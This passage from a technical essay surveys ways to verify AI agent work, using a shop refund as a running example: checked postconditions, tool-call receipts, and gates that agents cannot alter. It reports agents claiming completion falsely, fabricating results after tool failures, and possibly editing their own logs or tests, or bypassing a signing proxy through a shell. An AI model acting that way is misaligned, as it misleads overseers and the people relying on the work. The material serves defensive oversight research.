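The list of protected fields has to be short because other customers' orders change all the time in a busy shop, so comparing the whole database would always find differences. The list might include the customer's other orders, their address and the price of the kettle, but the check will miss damage to anything not on it.

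Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two ordinary agents on 36 tasks, all using GPT-5.6 Sol. A run passed if it met every applicable condition out of ten, such as reaching the required final state, leaving protected fields untouched and following the user's latest instruction. TaskVM passed 21 tasks, an agent that acted directly on screenshots passed 18, and an agent that planned first passed 17. These differences could easily be due to chance, so the causes of failure are more informative. The direct agent often stopped before a web application had saved its changes, and the planning agent altered neighbouring form fields when it revised its plan. A check on the final state can catch unsaved changes, but catching altered fields requires a list of what must stay the same.

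TaskVM reads only what a person could see on the screen, a limitation that Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A booking page that shows a new date doesn't prove that the airline has processed a refund. For the same reason, the word "refunded" on the shop's order page is weaker evidence than the payment service's record.

### The refund procedure with its checks

The table applies these rules to all six steps. It splits the email into two parts because one is much easier to check than the other. A check is decisive if passing it shows that the step had its intended result, and partial if passing it shows only that some of the postcondition holds.

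| Step | Postcondition | Evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the order | The order belongs to this customer and is the one they wrote about | Order database, customer's message | Partial |
| 2. Read earlier tickets, report abuse | The agent read every ticket and reported any sign of abuse | None in the shop's records | None |
| 3. Decide under the policy | The customer claimed within 30 days, and the kettle arrived damaged | Dates of purchase and message; nothing on the damage | Partial |
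| 4. Pay the refund | Exactly one new refund of 60 euros, to the original card | Payment service's records before and after | Decisive |
| 5. Update the order record | The record shows the refund, and its other fields are unchanged | Order database before and after | Decisive |
| 6a. Send the email | One new message to the customer's address | Mail server's log | Decisive |
| 6b. Explain the decision | The explanation is correct and clear | Text of the email | None |

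In the run described earlier, the agent failed at steps 2 and 5. The check on step 5 would catch the missing update because the order record still showed no refund, but nothing in the table would catch the unread tickets at step 2.

A program can check part of the claim's eligibility by arithmetic. The customer bought the kettle twelve days before writing, which is within the 30-day limit. No record shows whether the kettle arrived cracked or the customer dropped it, and a photograph would show the crack but not when it happened.

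The check on step 1 is partial for a different reason. A program can confirm that the order belongs to the customer's account and contains a kettle. But if the customer bought two kettles, someone has to interpret the message to find out which one broke. This uncertainty also affects the payment, because the check on step 4 takes its expected price from the order the agent chose.

Some steps lack a check because the instruction is vague. The shop's policy doesn't define "any sign of abuse", for example. If the policy asked the agent to refer accounts with three or more damage refunds in six months, a query could count the refunds, and that part of step 2 would have a decisive check. But the shop would then miss any abuse that didn't fit the rule. Checking the email has a similar limitation. A program can look for the right amount in the text, but it would also pass a nonsensical email that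 contained "60 euros".

### What share of instructions can have a check

In the table, three of the seven rows have a decisive check. Li and colleagues give figures for a larger set of instructions. They built SpecHarness, a harness that turns written instructions into checks and prevents the agent from finishing until the required ones pass. It starts with everything the agent can see, including the task, guidelines, files and any skills, which are reusable instructions for a particular kind of work. A language model divides this material into short units and gives each a label:

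- **Hard**: a mandatory requirement with a check that can stop the agent.
- **Advisory**: guidance for the agent that can't stop it.
- **Abstain**: a unit that SpecHarness declines to turn into a rule.
- **Residual**: remaining context, which the agent still sees.

An instruction can be a hard requirement only if it is mandatory, its details come from the source text, an authorised source of evidence exists, and the program that checks it has passed a qualification test. To qualify, the program must apply a fixed criterion linked to the source text, use inputs that SpecHarness can observe directly, such as the files in the workspace, and always give the same answer for the same state. Li and colleagues ran each program on correct results, deliberate violations, missing or malformed input, and failures of the evidence source. Of 278 candidate programs for SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks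 in which agents use tools to produce files and other results, 250 qualified.

One of those tasks is to build an interactive chart on a web page. The agent must save the page at a set location, together with a local copy of D3, a library for drawing charts. SpecHarness makes this a hard requirement, and its check confirms that the files exist and that the page uses the local copy. Other checks have to establish whether the chart shows the right data.

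In the refund procedure, steps 4 and 5 and the 30-day limit would be hard requirements. "Explain the decision" would be advisory, and SpecHarness might abstain from writing a check for "any sign of abuse" because the text gives no criterion for it.

Three figures relate to the share of instructions that can have a check. On 14 separate development tasks, 55 of 65 units, or 85%, had at least a possible check. Of the candidate programs for the main benchmark, 90% qualified. When Li and colleagues enforced the checks, 35 of the 164 remaining failures, or 21%, concerned requirements that no hard check covered. These are percentages of different things, so multiplying them wouldn't give an overall share. Dividing the 250 hard requirements by the 509 directions that the model extracted from the tasks wouldn't give one either, because one requirement can combine several directions.

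A large majority of the instructions in SkillsBench can have some check, though not always a decisive one. The share is probably lower in ordinary work. SkillsBench scores every task with a deterministic program, so its instructions already describe results a program can test. A customer service handbook has many more instructions like "be helpful".

### What agents did with and without the checks

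Li and colleagues first ran seven models without enforcement. The models satisfied between 79.6% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and 86.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) of the 509 directions. Each task has about six directions, so an agent can satisfy most of them and still fail. Agents claimed completion more often than they passed the official tests, by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points.

The published results for that second measurement are partly inconsistent with the paper's description of the runs. According to the paper, every run without enforcement ended with a claim of completion, which would make the gap equal to the failure rate. The two match for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but for the other four models the gap is 7 to 14 points smaller than the failure rate. Some of those models' runs may have ended without a claim.

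Li and colleagues then ran the same models with SpecHarness, which reported failed checks to the agent and let it repair its work. They also tested SpecHarness on GuideBench, which has 1,042 tasks where an agent must make a decision under written guidelines. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Measure | SkillsBench, without | SkillsBench, with | GuideBench, without | GuideBench, with |
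|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the official tests | 61.1% | 73.1% | 86.2% | 91.3% |
| Requirements not satisfied | 17.4% | 9.3% | 10.4% | 5.0% |
| Accepted as complete but failed | 32.8% | 12.8% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

The first row is the best evidence that the checks helped, because SpecHarness never had access to the official tests. The second row comes from the same checks the agent used to find what to fix, so some improvement was almost certain. Every model passed more SkillsBench tasks, with gains from 6.9 points for Kimi K3 to 17.2 for Gemini. But the agents also received feedback and extra chances, and used about 1.5 times as many tokens. The comparison can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of taking the final verdict away from the agent.

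Enforcement didn't make acceptance reliable. Of the 609 SkillsBench runs, 164 still failed the official tests, and the published rates imply that SpecHarness had accepted 78 of these as complete. Besides the 35 failures outside the hard requirements, there were 51 in which the agent ran out of attempts, 28 in which it left a known requirement unmet, and 22 in which it encountered a broken or unavailable check. The remaining 28 came from a mismatch with the official tests.

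A further experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol supports leaving some instructions unchecked. When Li and colleagues dropped the qualification test and let any check stop the agent, the share of runs wrongly accepted fell from 6.9% to 5.7%, but the pass rate also fell, from 85.1% to 79.3%. Poor checks stopped some good work: of the tasks the agent had passed without enforcement, it passed 90.3% in this setup, compared with 96.8% under the full system.

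### Checks that a planner writes

SpecHarness derives its checks from existing instructions, while VeriMAP, the system that caught the wrong olympiad answer, has a model write the steps and the checks together. The planner, GPT-4.1 in the main experiments, divides a task into subtasks and identifies which ones depend on others. For each subtask, it writes an instruction, names the inputs and outputs, and adds verification functions, either as Python code or as questions for a language model. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, carries out one subtask at a time and is not given the whole task.

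If any function fails, the subtask fails. The smaller model gets the error message and can make up to three attempts. If all three fail, the planner writes a new plan. The planner never sees the benchmark's own tests.

Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with GPT-4.1 working alone and with a second system that, like VeriMAP, planned and replanned. The second system used one general check, which asked a language model whether the output followed the subtask's instruction. The last two columns show the average number of VeriMAP's checks per task.

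| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 alone | Planning with a general check | VeriMAP | Python checks | Language-model checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 0.25 | 7.36 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 8.71 | 1.75 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 14.15 | 2.41 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 6.39 | 1.46 |
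| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 10.96 | 5.07 |

VeriMAP had the best result on each benchmark, but some margins were small. It beat GPT-4.1 on its own by two problems out of 500 on the olympiad set and three out of 74 on BigCodeBench-Hard. It beat the general check by about 12 points on both. VeriMAP also sets a fixed format for everything passed between subtasks, so its checks may not account for the whole gain.

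The benefit also depended on the planner. With o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, VeriMAP solved 68.4% of the olympiad problems, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4, it answered 64.6% of the MultiHopRAG questions, compared with 84.4% for the model alone. In the Sonnet comparison, VeriMAP gave most of the work to the much weaker GPT-4o mini, and checks can't fully make up for that. All of these models are well behind current ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how a planner would do today.

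### When the check repeats the agent's misreading

A model that misunderstands a task can write a check that repeats the misunderstanding. Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, but the model reads this as 30 days from purchase. It then refuses a valid claim and writes a check that counts from the purchase date. The check passes, using genuine records and correct arithmetic.

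VeriMAP's error rates provide some support for this objection. Wrong answers passed all the checks on 55.4% of the olympiad problems. VeriMAP got 58.8% of the problems wrong, so if the 55.4% is a share of all problems, as it appears to be, the checks passed about 94% of the wrong answers. On GSM8K, the checks passed every wrong answer. On BigCodeBench-Hard, they passed only about 39% of the wrong programs, but they also rejected correct programs on 21.6% of all tasks.

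The cause could also be weak checks rather than a shared misreading. A check that tests only whether the answer is a whole number would pass most wrong answers even if the planner understood the problem. One way to tell the two apart would be to run the failed problems' checks on the known correct answers. Checks based on a misreading should reject many of those answers, while checks that are merely weak should accept them.

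Other systems try to catch bad criteria before using them. *HEXIS* (2026) describes a compiler that extracts rules from an agent's written instructions, requires a quotation for each, and discards any rule whose quotation isn't in the document. This stops a model from inventing a requirement, but the refund model could quote "within 30 days" accurately and still count from the wrong date.

*TellOnce* (2026) describes a test that could catch that error. The system turns a user's corrections to a coding agent into lasting rules. Before it activates a check for a rule, one model call writes examples that comply with the rule, violate it or fall outside it. A separate call labels the examples without seeing the intended answers. The check becomes active only if the labels match those answers and the check gives the expected result on every example. For the refund policy, one example might be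 a kettle that the customer bought 35 days ago and received 28 days ago. If the two calls interpreted the policy differently, their answers for the kettle would differ. If they made the same mistake, the check would still become active, just as two teams of programmers can make the same error in a pseudo-oracle. Yang and colleagues mention this risk for TaskVM, where one model fills every role in separate conversations.

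Comparison with outside criteria is a stronger test. After fixing SpecHarness's directions, Li and colleagues compared them with the 585 official test functions for SkillsBench. For 573 of these (98%), the model had extracted a direction about the same general kind of requirement. Only 406 (69%) also matched in details such as the particular file or field, and a wrong detail can make a check pass or fail wrongly.

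More careful reading can't fix an instruction that leaves out what its writer wanted. *SkillSpec* (2026) describes a system that compares what a skill is supposed to do with what its code does. It reports that models reasoned about the code reliably, and that the main bottleneck was natural-language instructions that didn't fully specify the intent. If a shop writes only "within 30 days" in a policy, two models may both assume that the period starts at purchase, but their agreement is no evidence of what the shop meant.

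Someone who knows the policy can settle this, but Mansoor and colleagues point out that each kind of task needs its own postconditions, and writing them takes engineering work. That work is easiest to justify for a procedure like the refund, where the shop can write the checks once and use them for every customer. For a request an agent will carry out only once, a model will probably have to write the check. The person who made the request can still read the check's criterion in plain language before the work starts, when a mistake like "30 days from purchase" is easier to spot than in a finished refund.

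## Records of tool calls as evidence

The payment service's records can confirm that the customer got the refund, but a record of the tool call is needed to show that the agent issued it. That record is only useful if the agent couldn't have written or changed it.

### Why the model must not write the evidence

The harness has the exact request and response of every tool call, but the agent's account of them can be wrong. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often agents give wrong accounts when a tool fails. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and set up one of nine kinds of tool failure in each run. In 17.3% of 2,100 runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

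The kind of failure mattered more than the model. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents failed honestly in 78.1% of runs. When a tool returned incomplete data that looked normal, they stated a false result in 38.3% of runs. In one case, a tool returned half of the rows, and the agent reported their sum as total revenue, giving $32,000 instead of $48,750.

Kaynar and colleagues then built a monitor that compares the agent's answer with the tool outputs. Its code rejects an answer if none of the main values appears in any output, and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. An earlier version, which asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones. With the new monitor, the share of runs with a fabricated result fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The code may not account for the whole drop, because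 a stronger model also watched the agent's steps and sent it corrections.

For this comparison, the checker must get the tool outputs through a channel the agent can't write to. If it took them from the agent's summary, it would be comparing one statement by the agent with another. A log file is better, but an agent with shell access may be able to edit it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, points out that a faulty or hijacked agent can omit, alter or invent entries in a log that it writes itself. The harness therefore has to record each call and store the record where the agent can't change it.

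An ordinary log stored this way is already good evidence. A receipt adds a signature, which lets a reader detect changes made after the harness wrote the record. This is most useful when records pass through several systems, or when an auditor reads them months later and doesn't trust every system that held them.

### How a receipt works

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a receipt system called NabaOS, which relies on two standard cryptographic functions. A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string, and in practice any change to the data gives a different string. An HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) is computed from a message and a secret key, so nobody without the key can produce a valid code for a new message.

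In Basu's example, a user asks about emails from Alice:

1. The model requests a search of the inbox.
2. The harness runs the search and writes a receipt with an ID, the tool's name, a hash of the input, a hash of the output, the number of results, some extracted facts such as the sender's name, and the time.
3. The harness signs the receipt with an HMAC, using a key the model never sees, and stores it.
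4. The model receives the search results and the receipt's ID, then writes its answer. It tags each factual claim with a type of support and the ID of a receipt.
5. A checker looks up each ID, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the receipt.

If the agent cites a search that never took place, the search's ID won't match any receipt. If the agent reports five emails and the receipt records three, the checker finds the mismatch. A claim that Alice seems worried is an inference, so the checker labels it as one and confirms only that there are emails from her. Models added the tags in 85 to 92% of answers, and NabaOS treats an answer without tags as entirely unsupported.

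Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the string signed in the published code contains only the ID, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone who could edit stored receipts could change the number of results from three to five, and the signature would still be valid. Adding the missing fields to the signed string would fix this.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. The answers were correct in 600 of them. The other 1,200 each contained an inserted error, with 200 errors of each type.

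| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Cites a tool call that never ran | 94.2% |
| Claims that a search found nothing when it had results | 91.3% |
| Misstates a fact from the output | 89.1% |
| Misstates the number of results | 87.6% |
| Presents an inference as a fact from the output | 82.3% |
| Cites a web page the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the correct scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six error types were equally common and their detection rates in the table average 87%. On either figure, NabaOS did better than the strongest alternative, a classifier based on features of the response, which caught 68% of the errors with a 10% false alarm rate.

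Real errors may be harder to catch than inserted ones, because a misleading paraphrase is harder to find than a wrong number. A receipt also can't correct errors in the tool's output. In the revenue example, the harness would have signed a valid receipt for half the rows, and the agent's total would have matched it.

### Binding a receipt to one claim

An agent can also cite a genuine receipt for the wrong claim. Suppose the same customer got 60 euros back for a toaster in March, and the agent cites that receipt as evidence that it refunded the kettle. The ID exists, the signature is valid and the amount matches.

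Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, close this gap by tying each receipt to a claim, its source and the run that produced it. The receipt records the exact position of the claim in the agent's output, along with the passage that supports it. It also identifies the version of the source document and contains a hash of the ordered events in the run, up to and including the answer. A final hash combines these parts. Apart from a fixed prefix, it is

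D_joint = SHA256(D_exec ‖ h_claim ‖ position ‖ H_evidence ‖ H_manifest),

where SHA256 is a widely used hash function and ‖ means joining strings end to end. D_exec is the hash of the events, h_claim and H_evidence are hashes of the claim and its evidence, and H_manifest is a hash of the details of the run and its sources. A checker rebuilds each part from the stored records. The toaster receipt would fail because it belongs to a different run.

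Hu and colleagues started with valid receipts and made 1,280 substitutions, such as attaching a receipt to another claim, moving it to another run or replacing the source with a different version. The checker detected 1,275. A simpler system, which stored a citation, a log of the run and a shared run ID, caught 94.5% of the swaps between runs but only 22.7% of the swaps between claims. A run ID would therefore catch the toaster receipt, but it would often miss a receipt from one step of a refund that the agent cites for another step of the same refund.

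A valid receipt doesn't mean the cited passage supports the claim. Two annotators judged 384 pairs of claims and passages, and a third settled disagreements. A rule that accepted every claim with a valid receipt would have passed 93.8% of the unsupported ones. Hu and colleagues reduced this to 7.3% by requiring, among other things, that the numbers, names and dates in the claim also appear in the passage. The stricter rule also rejected 14.6% of the supported claims.

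### Requiring evidence before a run can end

These checks apply to what the agent claims, so an agent can avoid them by leaving something out. In the refund run, a final message that never mentioned the order record would contain no false claim about step 5.

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes evidence-carrying termination, which starts from a list of required items that the agent doesn't write. To end a run as complete, the agent has to submit a certificate with an entry for every item, consisting of

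(item, value, receipt IDs, operation).

The operation is how the value is derived from the receipts, for example by copying a number or adding several. A program checks that each receipt exists, comes from a successful call and concerns the right subject and dates. It then repeats the operation and compares the result with the agent's value. If any check fails, the run continues and the agent gets the reasons. Because the certificate has a fixed structure, the program doesn't have to interpret the agent's prose.

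Liu first tested this on snapshots from 36 synthetic tasks, each with eight deliberate faults, such as a missing item or a tool error hidden inside a response that looked successful. The system approved none of the 288 faulty snapshots, while a critic component taken from existing agent software approved 252. But Liu designed the faults to match the requirements the system checks, and the critic decided every case by simple built-in rules. A language model that read the whole trajectory did better than the critic, approving 56 of the faulty snapshots, but it also did not end the task for 18 of the 36 correct ones.

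In a second test, agents continued working from an incomplete state. None of 66 runs ended too early under evidence-carrying termination, compared with 40 of 66 under the critic and its usual controller. Including runs that started from a complete state, agents finished with proper support in 97 of 132 runs under evidence-carrying termination and 92 of 132 under the critic and its controller. The requirement therefore didn't prevent agents from finishing in this test, although they took about 0.9 more turns per run.

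The guarantee depends on the list and on the program that writes the receipts. If the shop forgets to list the order record, the agent can finish without updating it. Liu's system also uses hashes with no secret key, so it can detect a mismatched record but not a consistent set of invented ones. It would need signed receipts to prevent such forgery.

### Signing outside the agent's process

A secret key protects receipts only if the agent can't access it. If the signing code runs in the same process as the agent, a malicious plugin might be able to read the key from memory. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) therefore moves the signing to a separate program that sits between the agent and tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The program records every call that passes through it.

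Epistemic Guard signs receipts with a private key instead of using an HMAC. An auditor can verify the receipts with the matching public key but can't use it to forge them. Each log entry also includes a hash linking it to the previous one, which exposes reordered entries.

The receipts record whether a call ran separately from whether it succeeded:

| What happened | `executed` | `ok` |
|---|---|---|
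| The tool finished normally | true | true |
| The tool ran and reported an error | true | false |
| The server rejected the call before running it, for example because an argument was invalid | false | false |
| The server crashed during the call | true | false |

If the service rejected the refund request before running it, the harness can correct the request and send it again. But if the server crashed, the refund may already have been issued, and a second request could pay the customer twice. The `true` in the last row is a cautious assumption, because the server could also have crashed before it did anything.

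Maxwell ran ten calls for each outcome, and Epistemic Guard classified all 40 correctly. It also rejected all 200 receipts that Maxwell had altered. These results cover only calls that go through the program. An agent with a shell could contact the payment service directly and leave no receipt.

Comparing the receipts with the agent's prose was much less reliable. In 60 live runs, Epistemic Guard caught 25 of 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of 34 acceptable replies, an accuracy of 76.7%. It didn't recognise some tool names, and it misread sentences in which the agent admitted a failed attempt. Accuracy was 93.2% in an earlier test on 250 replies, but 100 of those replies came from chats without any tools. A shop could avoid much of this problem by having the agent submit structured claims, as Liu does.

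Whoever runs the signing program can still forge receipts, because they hold the private key. If the shop hires another company to run its refund agent, that company can forge them. Figuera proposes that the payment service sign a receipt for each call it gets, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, so computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. But services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. The log's operator might also withhold some receipts when the owner asks for them.

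### Proof of action and proof of effect

Suppose the shop has a receipt for step 4, with a valid signature that ties it to this run and this order. The receipt shows that the agent requested a refund of 60 euros and that the payment service returned "accepted", but not that the money arrived, that 60 euros was the right amount or that the refund was due.

The receipt proves that the agent acted, but only the state of the payment service can prove what effect the action had. Mansoor and colleagues draw the same distinction between a response channel, through which the agent receives a tool's response, and an effect channel, through which the tool changes the world. A receipt records exactly what came through the response channel, including any errors.

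When a receipt records a timeout, the refund may or may not have gone through, so Mansoor and colleagues check the service's state before repeating the call. They also attach an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when the harness repeats a request. A service that supports these keys carries out the request at most once.

The table ranks the evidence for the refund from weakest to strongest.

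| Evidence | Who produces it | What it can show | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's sentence | The model | The agent claims that it paid the refund | The agent may never have made the call |
| Harness log | The harness | The harness sent a request for 60 euros | The service may have rejected it or never received it |
| Service's response | The payment service, at the time of the call | The service accepted the request | The payment may fail later |
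| Later read of the service's state | The payment service, in reply to the harness | A completed refund of 60 euros exists | Someone else may have paid it, or it may not have been due |

Signing a log entry makes it harder to alter, but the entry still shows only that the harness sent the request, so it doesn't move up this ranking. The service's response also reaches the checker through the harness, so it is only as reliable as the harness unless the service signs it. The harness should choose the query for the later read, because an agent that picked the wrong order in step 1 might look up the refund for that order and find everything in place.

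The ranking applies to whether the customer got the money, but the harness log is better evidence of who paid it than the service's final state. To check both, the harness can take the refund's ID from the service's response and look it up later. If the service lists that refund as completed, the customer got the money and the payment came from the agent's call.

This works for the payment because the payment leaves a result that the harness can read afterwards. Reading the tickets in step 2 leaves no such result, so the best available evidence is the harness's log of which tickets the agent opened.

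## Who may record a step as done

Someone or something has to compare a step's postcondition with reliable evidence and record the result as the step's status. The table shows three ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the criterion | Where the evidence comes from | Who decides the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asserts | The agent | The agent's own account | The agent |
| The agent checks its own work | The agent | Tools that the agent runs | The agent |
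| A separate gate decides | The author of the procedure | Systems that the gate reads directly | The gate |

Some developers use the first arrangement knowingly. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an open-source harness that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published in August 2026. The harness assigns one goal to a series of fresh agents until one reports success. DeepSeek's documentation calls this "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later. The harness accepts a declaration only with human input or from the current round of work. This prevents an outdated agent from closing the goal, but doesn't make the declaration any more likely to be true.

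### When the agent checks its own work

Agents that write code usually test it before they report success. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how informative those tests are. They ran ten models as terminal agents, which type commands into a command line. Each model attempted all 89 tasks in the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark three times.

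Three judge models read each trajectory, marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution, and recorded the result of the agent's next round of checks. Luo and colleagues then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests. The tests showed whether the solution was correct when the agent checked it, before any repairs. The replay worked in 98% of cases.

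Agents checked their first complete solution 99.53% of the time, although the harness had no instruction to do so. Their checks detected 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected. The solution was wrong 92.65% of the time when a check reported an error, but it was right only 51.52% of the time when a check found none.

That last figure is low partly because most first solutions were wrong. Out of 100 first solutions, about 32 were correct, and the agents' checks passed 29 of these. The checks also passed about 26 of the 68 wrong solutions. A harness that recorded "done" after every clean check would therefore accept about 55 solutions, nearly half of them wrong.

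The table shows five of the ten models and the average for all ten.

| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Correct when the check found no error | Detected errors repaired | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 54.1% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
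| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

The weakest model detected a larger share of its own errors than GPT-5.5 did. This may be because weak models make more obvious errors, such as programs that don't run, while strong models' remaining errors are ones they wouldn't think to test for. Having each model check the others' solutions would help test this explanation.

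On 20 trajectories that people had checked, the three judge models' labels were right between 77% and 87% of the time. All the runs used one harness, so agents might check their work more or less often in a different harness.

Self-checks are still useful. Average accuracy rose by 25.4 percentage points between the first solution and the last as agents checked and repaired their work. Training can increase the benefit. Luo and colleagues had three smaller models produce a first solution, had a stronger model check and repair it, and trained the smaller models on those checks and repairs. The smaller models' final accuracy rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points. But even the best of the three failed more than a third of the tasks, so its own checks would remain a poor basis for recording a step as done.

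### Why real test output can mislead

An agent doesn't write the output of a compiler or a test, but it chooses what to test. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes a script to wait for a database to start. The script misreads the database's address when it includes a port number, and the agent finds the error because it happens to try such an address. If it had tried only addresses without a port number, the output might have been just as real but shown no problem.

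Bhardwaj and colleagues define a related fault they call self-attestation. A check on a subject s extracts a value f(s) and applies a criterion Q to it. The check is self-attested if s can set f(s) whether or not the property that Q describes is true. A subject without that property can then pass, however strict Q is.

One of their examples is a program in their own software that installed a package. It was tested against a stand-in for Python that allowed every installation, but many real systems block that kind of installation. The test kept passing while the program failed for users.

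The harness can fix this by supplying the values it already has. In the refund procedure, it can use the order number that a person or an earlier check confirmed, instead of taking the number from the agent.

### A gate the agent can't write to

A gate is the part of the harness that runs an oracle, and only the gate may record a step as done. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe this arrangement as a bounded loop (W, G, B), where W is the worker, usually an agent, G is the gate, and B is a budget that limits the number of attempts.

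Before the run, the author of the loop lists files that the worker may not change. These include the gate's code, its reference data and any test settings. The worker and gate are independent if they meet three conditions:

- They are separate objects.
- The gate doesn't read the worker's transcript.
- The gate's code is among the protected files.

Many production systems keep a validation step in the same code repository as the work. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that this meets only the first condition, because one commit (a saved set of changes) can alter both the work and its test. The second condition also matters, because a gate that uses the agent's account can give the wrong result when that account is misleading. Advani's judges, for example, rated runs as more complete when the agent used confident language.

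The loop runs as follows:

1. The worker makes an attempt.
2. The harness stops the run if any protected file has changed.
3. The gate reads the files and returns a verdict.
4. The harness adds the verdict to a ledger, a record that it can only append to.
5. If the gate passed the work, the loop ends as `DONE`. Otherwise the worker tries again, until it runs out of attempts or stops making progress.

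The central theorem is that if a whole run ends as `DONE`, the ledger contains a passing verdict for every step. The proof follows the order of the instructions. Only one line of the procedure can return `DONE`, and it does so only after the gate has passed the work and the harness has written the verdict to the ledger. The worker's claim can't affect the result because it isn't an input to the gate or to any condition in the procedure. A run is done only if every step is done, so the same argument applies to each step.

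Someone who has only the files from a run can check this afterwards. The ledger links its entries by hashes, as Epistemic Guard's log does, so a reader can detect a changed entry. However, the last entry, which holds the final verdict, has no later entry to reveal a change, and anyone who can rewrite the whole file can produce a new, consistent chain. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend copying the final hash to a place the run can't reach, such as a separate build log.

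The theorem guarantees that a verdict exists, but the verdict may be wrong. If the gate for step 5 checks only whether the order record exists, it will pass a record that shows no refund, and the run will still satisfy the theorem. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 defects in the gates of their own published catalogue, so this is a realistic risk. Independence here means only that the worker can't change the gate, so if the same model wrote the gate and did the work, both may contain the same mistake.

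The definitions assume that the worker can change only files in its workspace. A refund agent changes records at a payment service, and the shop can't undo a payment by restoring a folder. The gate can read those records instead of files, but the loop retries after a rejection, which could pay the customer twice. The shop would need idempotency keys, or a rule that a person handles any rejected payment.

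### When the check itself is broken

Suppose a gate can't read a data file because its format is invalid. If the agent wrote the file, the agent should get the error message and try again. If the file contains the gate's own reference data, the same error should stop the run, because the agent isn't allowed to fix that file.

The gates that Bhardwaj and colleagues describe can return three verdicts. `PASS` means the condition holds, `REJECT` means it doesn't, and `INCAPACITY` means the gate couldn't judge the work. When a file is faulty, the choice between `REJECT` and `INCAPACITY` depends on who owns the file, which the list of protected files already shows. A gate may return `INCAPACITY` only if the harness called it incorrectly or a protected file is missing or unreadable. An empty or malformed file from the agent doesn't qualify, because the gate can still judge it.

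They learned the value of this rule from mistakes in 24 of their gates, which counted an empty or malformed file from the agent as a broken check. This ended the run, although the agent could have corrected the file on its next attempt.

The natural equivalent in a harness is to record a passed step as done, a step that ran out of attempts as failed, and a step with a broken check as unverified. Recording a broken check as a failure would count against the agent even though its work may be fine. The shop would also need to add cases that don't arise with files, such as a payment service being offline when the gate tries to read it.

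A "failed" status can also be wrong if the agent never ran. In one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' loops, the agent program lacked a setting it needed and exited each time without doing anything. The loop used up its four attempts and reported that the worker had failed. A harness can avoid this by checking its own log for at least one model or tool call by the agent.

### Sending work back to an earlier step

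A failed check sometimes reveals a mistake in an earlier step. If the gate for step 4 finds that the order's card doesn't belong to the customer, retrying the payment won't help, because the agent has to identify the order again. In what Bhardwaj and colleagues call a repair, the harness returns the earlier step, and every step that depends on it, to pending and restores their attempts.

Restoring attempts creates a risk that the procedure will never end. A step that fails could send work back to step 1, use up its new attempts, and send the work back again. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore allow at most R repairs in the whole run and never restore that number. If step v may make m_v attempts, the total number of attempts A satisfies

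A ≤ (R + 1) Σ m_v.

With six steps, three attempts per step and two repairs, the limit is 3 × 18 = 54 attempts. The proof tracks the repairs left and the attempts left. Each attempt reduces the number of attempts left. A repair can raise that number but always reduces the number of repairs left, so the run can't continue forever.

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that the repair budget has to be global. If each step had its own budget, two steps could keep triggering repairs while each still appeared to have some left. This argument applies if a repair restores the steps' repair budgets along with their attempts. If nothing restored them, separate budgets would also run out, after at most as many repairs as their total. So the budget must be one that no repair can restore, and a single budget for the whole run is the simplest way to meet that requirement.

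The harness must also keep its count of repairs somewhere that survives a crash. Bhardwaj and colleagues count repairs from the ledger. When they kept the count in the program's memory instead, each restart reset it, and their test never finished.

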